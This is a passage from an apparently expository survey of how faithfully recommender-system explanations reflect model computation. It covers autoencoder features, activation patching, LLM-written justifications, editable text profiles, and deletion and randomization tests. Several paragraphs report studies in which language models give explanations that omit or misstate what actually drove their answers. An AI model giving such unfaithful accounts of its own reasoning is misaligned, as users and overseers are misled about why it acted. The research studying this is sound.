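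In Wang and colleagues' tests of SASRec on MovieLens, about 36 percent of top-ten lists contained a feature's named concept when that feature was active. Multiplying the activation by 10 raised this to 48 percent, and multiplying it by −10 lowered it to 4 percent. The rates for unrelated concepts changed by at most half a percentage point. Arviv and colleagues changed the representation of an item instead of a user. When they raised one feature in Bob Dylan's embedding, he appeared in the top thirty recommendations for people who mainly listened to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music.

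Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, found a much weaker effect. They trained a matrix factorization model on Amazon fashion products and used an autoencoder to turn its 20-number item embeddings into 50 features. The autoencoder had a Matryoshka design, so it had to reconstruct the embedding from the first five features alone, then from the first ten, and so on. This should make the early features general and the later ones specific. Claude Opus 4.5 named each feature from the titles and categories of 25 products, and six of the names concerned women's clothing.

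Multiplying those six activations by 1.5 for 50 users raised the share of women's products in their top 50 from 53 to 54 percent, and halving the activations lowered it to 52 percent. Each percentage point is about 25 of 2,500 products. Alfasi and colleagues do not report the effect of changing six randomly chosen features. The weak result may be partly due to the autoencoder having learned from product embeddings, while the test changed user representations.

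The names are doubtful too. Most of the recommended products were for women, so "women's apparel" would fit many groups of products. One of the six features had the lowest similarity score of all 50, meaning that the products activating it were unusually dissimilar. Alfasi and colleagues conclude that names and similarity scores measure different aspects of interpretability, but the name or the score could also be wrong. The score uses cosines between the recommender's embeddings, and Steck and colleagues showed that such cosines can depend on arbitrary rescaling.

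Even a strong effect from raising a feature can be easy to produce. Wang and colleagues made their changes just before SASRec takes the dot product of the user's embedding with each item's. Adding any vector to the user's embedding at that point raises the scores of all films whose embeddings point in roughly the same direction. Adding the average embedding of all horror films would therefore probably produce more horror recommendations, whether or not the autoencoder had found a horror feature.

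To explain an existing recommendation, a researcher needs to set an active feature to zero and see whether the film disappears, much as a counterfactual explanation deletes a film from the history. Klenitskiy and colleagues tried this with the science fiction feature for a user whose recommendations were all science fiction, and only some of the films disappeared. The rest disappeared when they set the feature to −2, but the autoencoder never produces negative activations in normal use. The user's recommendations evidently depended on more than that feature.

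### What activation patching can establish

Language-model researchers often use a related test called activation patching. They run a network on one input and save an internal value, then run the network on a second input with the saved value replacing the corresponding one. The change in the output measures the effect of that value.

Van Marken and Petcu used patching on a search engine's ranking model, which scores documents for a query much as a recommender scores items for a user. They added a word from the query to one copy of a document and a filler word to another, then copied internal values from the model's run on the first copy into its run on the second. For highly ranked documents, three of the model's 72 attention heads were mainly responsible for the extra query word's effect, compared with four in the experiment they were repeating.

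Patching one internal value at a time can miss effects that appear only when two values change together. For a user of the toy recommender who has watched only film A, changing the value for B or C alone from 0 to 1 leaves T's score at 1. Changing both raises it to 3.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) studies how much this approach can miss. Suppose linear connections join the parts of a network, and the output could be any cubic formula in the parts' values. Testing the parts one at a time leaves 30 percent of the formula's dimensions undetermined with two parts, and 71 percent with five. Kadu and colleagues propose measuring one part's effect twice, before and after changing another part. In the toy example, the effect of B is 1 − 1 = 0 without C and 3 − 1 = 2 with it, so the test reveals an interaction of 2.

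Kadu and colleagues tried this on two attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Changing the first head altered the second head's effect by only 2.62 percent of its usual size in the median run. The simpler method would have been nearly right in that case, but they argue that researchers cannot know this without the extra measurement. They call the result exploratory.

These results all come from language models, but the algebra also applies to recommenders. When a dot product comes right after the altered embedding, as in RecSAE's tests on SASRec, the effects of changing several features add up. A given change then has the same effect on T's score for every user, although whether T moves above its rival still depends on the other features. Neural collaborative filtering has nonlinear layers after the embeddings, and Klenitskiy and colleagues changed features in the first of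 GPTRec's three blocks. In both cases, one feature's effect may depend on the others, so testing each feature separately is not enough.

### Which of Rudin's objections apply

Supporters of sparse autoencoders contrast them with methods that justify a recommendation from outside the model. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) write in *From Knots to Knobs* that their features, unlike most existing methods, let people inspect a recommender's internal mechanics. LIME can match a recommender's outputs without using any of its internal values, whereas an autoencoder at least describes values that the recommender computes.

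The autoencoder is still a second model, so Rudin's objection that such a model cannot be completely faithful applies to it. When Wang and colleagues replaced SASRec's user representations with reconstructed ones, its accuracy on the music data, measured by NDCG, fell from 0.158 to 0.121, a loss of almost a quarter. They point out that the working recommender doesn't have to use the reconstruction, so users need not be affected, but the features still leave out something the recommender was using. LightGCN lost no accuracy on MovieLens in the same test. Spišák and colleagues likewise find that reconstruction harms some recommenders less than others, and call Wang and colleagues' earlier conclusions over-optimistic.

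Using more features reduces the error but makes the explanation longer. Klenitskiy and colleagues' preferred autoencoder lowered GPTRec's NDCG only from 0.100 to 0.098, but it used about 102 active features on average to describe 64 numbers. With about nine active features, the score was 0.087.

For a recommender that ends in a dot product, an engineer can at least state the error for each recommendation. If hⱼ is a feature's activation, dⱼ its direction and t film T's embedding, then

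score of T = Σ hⱼ(dⱼ · t) + b′ · t + (x − x̂) · t

The last term is the part of the score that the features do not explain. For example, the user (2, 1) and the film (3, −1) have a score of 5. If b′ is zero and two features reconstruct the user as 1.9 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), the features contribute 5.7 and −0.8, which leaves 0.1 unexplained. A platform could withhold the explanation whenever the last term is large enough to change the ranking.

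Rudin's point that a surrogate can be right for the wrong reasons is harder to answer. The user at (0.6, 0.8) could be described exactly with either two features or one. The autoencoder used the single feature because that made the total activation smaller, which is no evidence that the recommender treats that direction as one concept. Steering can't show whether it does, because adding 1 of the third direction changes the embedding in exactly the same way as adding 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second.

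Features also don't show how the recommender computed their activations from the history. An engineer could attribute a feature's activation to the films in the history, but would again have to choose a baseline and a method. Rudin complained about having two models to troubleshoot, and using a language model to name the features adds a third.

None of this makes autoencoders less faithful than the earlier methods. A fair comparison would remove the features cited in one explanation and the films cited in another, then check which explanation better predicts how the recommendations change. Wang, Arviv, Alfasi and their colleagues do not report such a test. Wang and colleagues compare RecSAE with two weak baselines, the original coordinates and a picture of SASRec's attention weights.

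### Whether the same features come back

If two equally good autoencoders find different features in the same recommender, an explanation based on either one partly reflects how that autoencoder was trained. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on language models by training autoencoders on different amounts of data. They compared each autoencoder with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, or pieces of text, and counted two features as the same only if their directions closely matched in both the encoder and the decoder.

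For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, 2 percent of features matched those of a reference autoencoder after 5 million tokens, 17 percent after 25 million and 29 percent after 50 million. The smaller autoencoders still reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the same features another would find. With a different type of autoencoder, 47 percent of features matched after 50 million tokens.

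Some of the loosely matched features also had quite different descriptions. One feature in the smaller autoencoder was about medical topics such as cancer, while its closest match in the reference was about mathematical expressions and computer code. The features in one closely matched pair had nearly the same description, and both were about comparative words, such as those that come before "than".

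Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, but they cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also learned substantially different features. However, other research they cite suggests that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, and that groups of them cover much the same directions from one run to the next. Claims about groups of features may therefore be safer than claims about individual features.

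These percentages may not carry over to recommenders, which have much smaller embeddings and often much less training data. Klenitskiy and colleagues found that the average correlation between features and genres varied between runs, so they averaged five runs for each setting. But that does not show whether the same features recurred, and Wang, Arviv, Alfasi and their colleagues do not report matching features across runs. Checking this should take little compute, since the compute needed for training depends mainly on the size of the embedding. A platform could train several autoencoders on the same recommender and use only the features that recur to explain its recommendations.

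## Explanations written in sentences

Users usually see an explanation as a sentence, such as "because you watched film B", rather than as attributions or a list of active features. To produce that sentence, a platform can fill in a fixed template, train a text generator on product reviews, ask a language model to justify another model's choice, or use one language model both to recommend and to explain. All of these methods can produce a convincing sentence, but they differ in how much the sentence depends on what the recommender computed.

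### Templates

A template is a fixed sentence with a gap, such as "You might like this because you watched ___". Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, describe template explanations as closely tied to the model's logic but too rigid to express subtler reasons. That tie depends on what fills the gap. The sentence describes part of the calculation if an engineer fills the gap with the film that contributed most to an EASE score, but not if the engineer uses the last film the user watched in the same genre, even though the sentence looks the same. Li and colleagues class templates as a post-hoc method, yet the template sentences in Balog and colleagues' tag recommender stated the preferences the recommender actually used.

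The fixed words can also be wrong. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, imagine a recommender that learns only from which people like which films. It recommends *The Bourne Identity* to a James Bond fan with the explanation that the film is about a spy. That is true of the film, but the system used other people's choices, not plots. An accurate explanation would be that people who liked Bond films also liked this one.

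Maes and colleagues call the original sentence factual but unfaithful. They contrast it with a factual error, in which a system tells a fan of *Casino Royale* that it recommends the same film because it is "also in Paris". A reader can catch the error about Paris by looking up the film, but needs to know how the recommender works to catch the one about spies.

### Text learned from reviews

Many research systems learn both to predict a user's rating of a product and to write the review that the user would write. Researchers then treat the generated review as the explanation. The rating and the review may come from the same embeddings, so they are somewhat connected, but training does not require the review to mention what determined the rating.

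Sani and colleagues give an odd example in which one system, PETER, explains a film recommendation with a sentence that begins by disparaging Mel Gibson. They also found that PETER produced only about 8 different sentences for every 100 hotel explanations, while 98 in 100 real reviews were unique. If hundreds of people receive "the pool is nice", that sentence can't explain much about why any one of them was recommended a particular hotel.

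*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) compared the output of six such systems with real reviews in five Amazon categories. A language model split each review into single claims, such as "the material feels cheap". A second language model then judged whether the claims in the user's review supported each claim in the generated text. The average share of supported claims ranged from 4.4 percent (an older network, on toys) to 32.9 percent (a system built on a language model, on sports goods).

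The same texts scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1. High BERTScores are easy to get. Sani and colleagues got 0.94 for "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I" when they compared it with a sensible sentence containing nearly the same words.

An unsupported claim may still be true, since a customer who doesn't mention a phone's battery may have had no trouble with it. Even a perfect score would show only that a system can predict reviews, not that its explanations are faithful.

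### Justifying another model's choice

A language model can write a reason for recommending any film if it knows the title. Whether that reason has anything to do with the recommender depends on what else is in the prompt. If a language model is told that the toy recommender's user has watched films A, B and C, and has to explain why T was recommended, it will probably mention the film that most resembles T. If that film is A, the explanation cites the only one of the three that had no effect on whether T ranked above its rival.

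In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to such reasons. Their recommender follows paths through a graph of users, films and film features, so the path to a film can serve as the reason for recommending it. One path runs from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user has watched, then to the drama genre, and then to *Dark Water*. The researchers gave a language model different combinations of the path, the user's history and instructions about the reader. Then 216 people and fourteen language models rated the resulting explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including transparency and persuasiveness.

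| What the prompt included besides the title | People's average | Language models' average |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, aim of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader, aim of transparency, history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay reader, history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| History | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave their highest ratings to explanations that a language model wrote with no information about the user's tastes or the recommender. The model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre for these explanations. The only version based on the recommender's actual path got the lowest ratings.

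Length probably accounts for part of the difference. The path explanations averaged about 28 words, and both people and language models tended to rate longer texts higher. The participants also judged recommendations made for someone else, so they were less likely to notice an invented preference. Even so, a company that used the participants' ratings to choose its explanations would have picked the invented ones. With the language models' ratings, it would have picked explanations based only on the user's history, which also don't describe how the recommender works.

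Sani and colleagues' own system, also called FIRE, gives the language model more information to include in the explanation. It uses XGBoost to predict whether a user will like an item, based on topics in past reviews, such as cleanliness or food quality. SHAP selects the topics that most influenced the prediction, and a language model turns them into a sentence. The predictions were about as accurate as those of the review-writing systems. For restaurants, FIRE scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best review-writing system scored 0.63.

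This connects the explanation to the computation, but the language model can still add to it. The prompt requires it to link something the user needs to something the item offers, such as exercise and a hotel gym. SHAP gives each topic a separate number, which does not show that XGBoost combined the two, so the language model may have made up the link. The researchers also check FIRE's explanations against the needs and features in users' reviews, although they argue elsewhere that a review does not give the system's reason.

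*RecExplainer* (2023) trains a language model as a surrogate for the recommender and has it explain the recommender's choices. Rudin's objection to surrogates applies here, since the language model could learn to make the same choices for different reasons. It would also have to explain its own choices accurately, which is a problem in itself.

### One model that recommends and explains

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that when the same language model picks a film and writes the reason, the stated reason isn't necessarily the real one. A language model writes its explanation by the same process it uses for everything else, and has no separate record of how it reached its answer. Asking for an explanation can also make its answers less accurate.

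In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) asked four language models to recommend items to fictional groups. The models' choices mostly matched what adding up the members' ratings would produce, but their explanations typically described averaging them. The two methods agree when everyone has rated everything, but can disagree when some ratings are missing. If three people give one film 4 and two people give another film 5, the first film has the higher total, 12 against 10, but the second has the higher average. Someone who believed the explanation would therefore expect the wrong film. The error is fairly mild, but it concerns the main step in the procedure.

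The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) says that displaying a language model's intermediate reasoning makes recommenders easier to analyse. That is true only if the displayed reasoning reflects what determined the recommendation, and evidence from other tasks suggests that it often doesn't.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or phrase into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the insertion. For example, a question might ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" could change the answer from "to help" to "to get the credit", and a faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation between whether the answer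 changed and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion was close to zero.

Rewarding the models for mentioning only the insertions that had mattered raised the correlation to as much as 0.66. Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to predict which insertions would change their answers. The models learned this about equally well, but were still poor at mentioning those insertions in their explanations. So a model can have information about what influences its answers and omit it from its explanations.

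These models are small by current standards, and larger ones seem to do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. But prompting the models with a rationale made their edits more like human reasoning and less faithful. A platform that adjusts its prompt until the explanations sound right could therefore make them less faithful.

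### A written profile as the input

A system can base its recommendations on a written profile of the user's tastes instead of generating a sentence after each recommendation. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) argued in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* that users could read and correct such a profile and take it to another service more easily.

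In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) built such a system for films and hotels. It finds up to five features that matter most in a user's past reviews, such as a hotel's pool, and uses a language model to summarize the relevant reviews in a short profile. GPT-2 then predicts the user's rating of an item from the profile and the item's title. A platform that displays the profile therefore shows all the information about the user that the model uses.

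The language models sometimes included actors or characters in the profiles that the reviews had not mentioned, and Ramos and colleagues warn that such additions may be false. But the recommender reads even the false statements in a profile, and the user can delete them.

Limiting the model to a short profile reduced its accuracy only slightly. For Amazon film ratings from 1 to 5, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.94, versus 0.93 for matrix factorization. For hotel ratings, it was 0.80 versus 0.79.

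Ramos and colleagues also tested whether editing a profile changes the recommendations. For 200 users whose profiles included no opinion on some feature, such as comedy, they had a language model add a liking for it. The recommender then ranked 100 items with that feature and 100 without. For every feature they tried, the share of top-ten items with that feature rose after the edit. Adding dislikes was harder, because most reviews are positive and the model was trained on few negative preferences.

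### What happened when others edited the profiles

*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) repeated the work in September using the original profiles. Its main run gave an error of 0.95 on films, close to the published figure, but its comparison of different inputs gave 1.06 for what appears to be the same setup.

Their tests of edited profiles were much less encouraging. They took a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies and changed the person's favourite genre to crime and mystery thrillers. The model then scored 330 films, 110 each from romance, action and crime. Predicted ratings rose by 0.086 for crime films, 0.066 for action and 0.059 for romance, but the differences between genres were not statistically significant. Crime films' share of the top 50 rose only from 28 to 30 percent.

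To find out why, the researchers had the model score 24 items for each of 25 real profiles. Nearly all of the variation in its predictions fitted the pattern

predicted rating ≈ (effect of the profile) + (effect of the item)

Only 4 percent depended on the combination of profile and item, or 16 percent when the model was also given item descriptions. When the effects of profile and item are simply added, a profile that adds 0.2 to one film's predicted rating adds 0.2 to every film's, so the order stays the same. Editing the profile therefore raises or lowers the user's predicted ratings overall, but has little effect on which films the model recommends.

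The accuracy figures did not reveal this because they came from items the user had already chosen and rated. Mamie and van den Bergh therefore mixed one such item with 99 that the user had never tried. The model ranked the chosen item above 54 percent of the others when given titles, and above 51 percent when also given descriptions. Guessing would give 50 percent. Ranking items by popularity reached 70 percent, and a matrix factorization model trained to rank items reached 81 percent.

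The researchers blame the training, not the written profile. The model learned to predict ratings only for items people had chosen, so it never saw a person paired with an item they would not have chosen. Training it to rank chosen items above unchosen ones might make the edits work, but the researchers have not tried this.

The two studies tested edits differently, so the second does not strictly refute the first. Ramos and colleagues edited hundreds of real profiles and used features from reviews, while Mamie and van den Bergh used a few short profiles and broad genres. Still, it would be surprising if edits gave users much control over a model that barely personalizes its rankings.

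The model's internal values could be misleading. The representation of the profile moved smoothly as the text changed from romance to crime, but this did not necessarily mean that the model had understood the edit. A probe trained on 1,500 real profiles identified the user's main genre only 45 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing romance. The researchers then pushed the representation directly from romance towards crime. The probe's estimated probability that the user preferred crime rose from 6 to 100 percent, but crime films moved by at most 0.2 places, on average, in the list of 330.

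Mamie and van den Bergh nevertheless conclude that the profiles make the recommender more transparent and easier to correct. Their results support the claim about transparency only in the sense that people can read the input, and give little support to the claim about correction. The GPT-2 model that processes the profile is still a black box. In Balog and colleagues' tag recommender, a person can calculate how deleting a statement will change a film's score, because the rule for using the statement is as readable as the statement itself. With a written profile, the user has to delete a sentence, run the model again and see what changes. In Mamie and van den Bergh's system, deleting a sentence about loving crime films would probably leave the list much the same.

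## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Most tests of faithfulness treat the explanation as a prediction about how the recommender would behave, then check the prediction. For example, finding out whether a sentence in a written profile matters requires deleting it and running the recommender again.

Users' opinions can't replace such tests. In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) found that people said they preferred explanations drawn as graphs but understood more from textual ones. Their preferences didn't reliably show which explanations they understood, let alone which matched what the model computed.

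An engineer who can run the model could judge an explanation method as follows:

1. Write down what the explanation predicts. "Because you watched B" might mean that film T would drop out of the top five without B.
2. Delete B from the user's history, leave the model's parameters alone, and see where T now ranks.
3. Repeat this for many users, and compare the results with those of a cheap rule, such as deleting random films or the films most similar to T.
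4. Give the model random parameters and explain it again. If the explanations stay the same, they don't depend on what the model learned.
5. Try the method on a recommender whose workings are already known.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes the items that an explanation names. An insertion test keeps those items and removes everything else from the history. Barkan and colleagues use both to evaluate SPINRec, with these measures for a recommended film T:

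POS = 1 if T stays in the top K recommendations without the named items, and 0 if it doesn't

DEL = (T's score without the named items) / (T's score with the full history)

INS = (T's score with only the named items) / (T's score with the full history)

They average each measure over users. A good explanation should have a low POS and DEL, because the items it names were necessary for the recommendation, and a high INS, because those items were nearly enough to produce it.

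In the toy recommender, T scores A + 2·B·C and beats its rival if it scores more than 1.5. The table shows the results for a user who has watched all three films, with K set to 1.

| Films named | T's score without them | POS | DEL | INS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients from an empty-history baseline give each film a credit of 1, so the engineer can't use them to choose which film to delete first. If the engineer breaks the tie alphabetically and deletes A, T is still the top recommendation and the explanation fails the test. A method that ranks B first passes after one deletion.

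The equal credits still divide T's 3 points correctly. But the deletion test counts a film as important only if removing it changes the recommendation, so a method can do badly on the test because the method measures something different.

The measures also rank explanations differently. If the explanation can name only one film, A scores best on INS, although it is the only film whose deletion makes no difference to the recommendation. If it can name two, A and B score best on DEL, while B and C, the answer most people would want, score best on INS.

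### SPINRec's results

Barkan and colleagues compared SPINRec with eight other explanation methods on three recommenders, explaining each user's top recommendation. One of the eight was a simple rule that ranks the items in a user's history by their similarity to the recommended item. The table gives POS for the top five on MovieLens, averaged over steps that gradually delete the history (lower is better).

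| Recommender | Similarity rule | SHAP4Rec | Deep SHAP | SPINRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 0.646 | 0.812 | 0.431 | 0.410 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.412 | 0.602 | 0.340 | 0.189 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.263 | 0.501 | 0.210 | 0.185 |

SHAP4Rec did worse than the similarity rule on all three recommenders, and again on the Yahoo music data. The well-regarded theory behind it is probably not the cause, since Deep SHAP approximates the same Shapley values differently and beat the similarity rule every time. SHAP4Rec groups similar data into ten clusters to save time, which may lose most of the detail.

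The averages include steps that delete most of a user's history, far more items than an on-screen explanation would cite. Barkan and colleagues therefore also tested deleting only the four items that each method ranked highest. Even when SPINRec, which did best, chose the items, the recommendation stayed in the top five for 91 percent of users with matrix factorization, 69 percent with the variational autoencoder and 64 percent with neural collaborative filtering.

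So a message like "because you watched these four films" would usually be wrong if users took it to mean that, without those four, the recommended film would have dropped out of the top five. But that is a demanding standard for an item that started in first place. Barkan and colleagues also report CDCG, a measure equal to 1/log₂(1 + rank), which is 1 for first place and 0.63 for second. For matrix factorization, it averaged 0.76 after the four deletions. Since every user whose recommendation stayed first counts as 1, at least 24 percent of users had a different film in first place.

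POS could be high even if SPINRec picked the best four films. If each of the roughly 95 films in an average MovieLens history contributes a little, there may be no set of four whose deletion removes the recommendation. Testing every set of four would show how far SPINRec is from the best possible result. For 95 films, this takes about 3.2 million runs of the recommender, which is feasible for a small sample of users. Deleting four random films would show how well chance does, but the comparison did not include this.

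### Choosing an explanation with the test that grades it

SPINRec calculates ten attributions for each recommendation, using different people's histories as baselines, and keeps the one that scores best on a measure of faithfulness. Most of the methods it is compared with produce only one. Picking the best of ten would raise SPINRec's score even if its attributions were no better than theirs on average.

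Barkan and colleagues tested a simpler version of SPINRec without the sampled baselines, so there were no alternative attributions to select from. It did no better than FIA, a much older method from 2019 that uses influence functions. After four deletions, the simpler version scored 0.916, 0.770 and 0.705 on the three recommenders, and FIA scored 0.916, 0.752 and 0.699. The full version did better, scoring 0.911, 0.687 and 0.637. That improvement could come from using more realistic baselines, as Barkan and colleagues believe, or from having several attempts at the test. To separate the two, researchers could give FIA ten attempts as well, or average SPINRec's attributions instead of selecting one.

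*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that some measures work too much like the methods they evaluate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found that scores based on removing words from a text are easy to optimize for. High scores on such tests may therefore reflect what a method's designers aimed for more than how well the method describes the model.

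I think selection weakens the comparison, but it is useful in a product because a platform that tells users a film would not have appeared without certain other films ought to check that claim before displaying it. SPINRec does roughly that for each user. Its results don't establish that integrating gradients from other people's histories is a better way to find the right items.

### Better measures and remaining inconsistencies

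Many of the same researchers had already criticized the older deletion tests. Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*, identify three problems with measures that the field had borrowed from computer vision:

- The measures mix items that support a recommendation with items that count against it. In EASE, for example, deleting a film with a negative weight raises the recommended film's score.
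- They average over the whole history, although a useful explanation names only a few items.
- They delete a fixed percentage of the history. Ten percent is two films for someone who has watched 20 and fifty for someone who has watched 500.

Their refined measures leave out the items that count against the recommendation and delete the same small number of items for every user. The four-item results for SPINRec use these measures.

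The refined measures can still rank methods quite differently. The table shows the four-item results for the variational autoencoder on MovieLens.

| Method | POS for the top five (lower is better) | INS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP4Rec | 0.978 | 0.70 |
| LIME-RS | 0.938 | 1.22 |
| Similarity rule | 0.906 | 3.29 |
| LXR | 0.906 | 3.87 |
| FIA | 0.752 | 2.70 |
| SPINRec | 0.687 | 4.52 |

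LXR was second best on insertion but only matched the similarity rule on deletion. FIA was second best on deletion but worse than the similarity rule on insertion. Nguyen and colleagues also found that no method was best on every measure when explanations had to name a definite set of changes.

Most of the INS values are above 1, which seems odd for a measure of how much of a score the named items recover. SPINRec's 4.52 means that the recommended film scored about four and a half times as high with only four films in the history as with all of them. The variational autoencoder divides a total probability of 1 among all items, and a history of four similar films probably gives it fewer interests to divide that probability among. INS therefore can't be read here as the share of the score recovered, and an explanation with an INS of 4.52 is not obviously more faithful than one with an INS of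 1.

Existing measures are also inconsistent because they vary with how well the underlying recommender performs, according to the abstract of *Beyond Top-1* by Mohammadi, Peintner and colleagues (ACM RecSys, September 2025). They studied whether testing several top recommendations, instead of only the first, makes the measures more consistent. Until researchers settle this, it is safer to compare explanation methods on the same recommender than to conclude from POS values of 0.91 and 0.64 that neural collaborative filtering is easier to explain than matrix factorization.

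None of these measures works for explanations of why T ranked above one particular film. Varasteh and colleagues found no established measure for these, so they defined their own, based on whether deleting the films named in the explanation moves the other film above T.

### Histories the model has never seen

Deletion tests, like counterfactual explanations, may create a history unlike anything in the training data. If T drops down the list, the cause may be that the deleted films mattered, or that the model behaves erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

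*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, however, a network's output can depend heavily on chance details of training, such as its random initial weights. Two networks that agree on every ordinary history could therefore fail the same deletion test in different ways.

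*GInX-Eval* (2023) gives an example from chemistry, where networks classify molecules as toxic or harmless. Explanation methods pick out the part of a molecule that supposedly makes it toxic. When the network receives only that part, its internal representation of the part is closer to those of harmless molecules, so the explanation fails the test even if the part is the right one. The paper also found that the faithfulness rankings of explanation methods changed from one dataset to another.

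Deleting items is a more realistic test for recommenders than deleting words is for text models. A history with one film removed still looks like a real history, since many people have short ones. Removing four films out of 95 should therefore be fairly safe, unless it leaves a gap such as the missing second part of a trilogy. Keeping only four films is riskier, especially if the dataset excludes people with very short histories, so I trust INS less than POS.

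One remedy is to train the model on histories with random items missing, so that altered histories resemble its training data. Another is to delete the items named in the explanation from the training data as well as from the user's history, then retrain. Both remedies produce a different model from the one that made the recommendation, so an explanation that passes the test may be right only about the new model.

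### Randomizing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed tests that don't require knowing the right explanation. They studied saliency maps, the highlighted pictures that Rudin criticized, for networks that classify images. In one test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. A map that describes what the network learned should change a good deal in both cases.

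Maps based on plain gradients changed when the researchers randomized the network, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same, however much of it they randomized. The guided backpropagation maps also looked remarkably like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without a network or training data. They had been convincing because they outlined the object in the picture.

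After randomization, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the attributions had changed, so inputs that had counted for the classification might now count against it. Adebayo and colleagues found that the input tends to dominate such maps, particularly when most of its values are zero, as in pictures of handwritten digits on an empty background.

A user's history is also mostly zeros, and integrated gradients with an empty history as the baseline can give nonzero attributions only to films the user has watched. The explanation will therefore list only films the user recognizes, even if the model is random. Because the list will look sensible either way, an engineer should compare the order and signs of the attributions before and after randomizing the model.

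Some recommender explanations would fail the test, such as a template that always names the last film of the same genre, because it gives the same reason for recommending T whatever the model's parameters are. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a procedure that scrambled the parameters into meaningless numbers would also give different results for different models.

The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomization tests on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version. When an image has only one object, a good map of a trained network and a poor map of a random one may both highlight it, so the original test can't easily distinguish them. For recommenders, this suggests testing on users with varied histories, where a random model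 has more chances to credit the wrong films.

### Planting the right answer

The two-object images also allow a more direct test, because the researchers knew which object determined the label. A good map should highlight only that object. Researchers could test recommender explanations the same way by simulating users who choose T only if they have watched both B and C, training a deep model on their choices, and checking whether the explanations include B and C.

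Planting a rule in the data doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. If all the invented users who watched B and C also watched film D, the model might rely on D instead. An explanation that named D would then be right about the model, but the test would count it as wrong. Whoever creates the data can avoid this particular problem by including some users who watched D but not B or C, then checking that the model predicts correctly for them.

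A test of faithfulness can easily become a test of plausibility. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) describes a "white-box recovery" test of RecPIE, a system that generates explanations for recommended places on Google Maps. The researchers used common sense to pick four cases in which the important places seemed obvious. In one, a person who had visited Joy Sushi and Yugen Ramen received a recommendation for Gochi Japanese Fusion Tapas, and the test counted the two Japanese restaurants as the right answer. But nobody had established that the model relied on cuisine. It could have relied on the restaurants' location. Some of the features that Wang and colleagues labelled as types of food may also have reflected location. An explanation that named a nearby shoe shop would have failed the test even if it was correct.

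A recommender whose calculation is fully known makes a better test. EASE gives the exact contribution of every film, so an engineer can hide the weights from an explanation method and see whether it recovers them. This test is fairly easy because most attribution methods are accurate for models that add up their inputs. A harder test would include products of inputs, such as B·C, which deep recommenders can represent but EASE can't.

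### When explanation methods disagree

An engineer without time for these tests might run several explanation methods and trust whatever the methods agree on, which appears to be common. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

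The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs came top, in what order, and whether they counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both methods' top k) / k

A stricter measure counts an input only if both methods also give it the same rank. Other measures account for the input's sign or compare the order of inputs the user selected.

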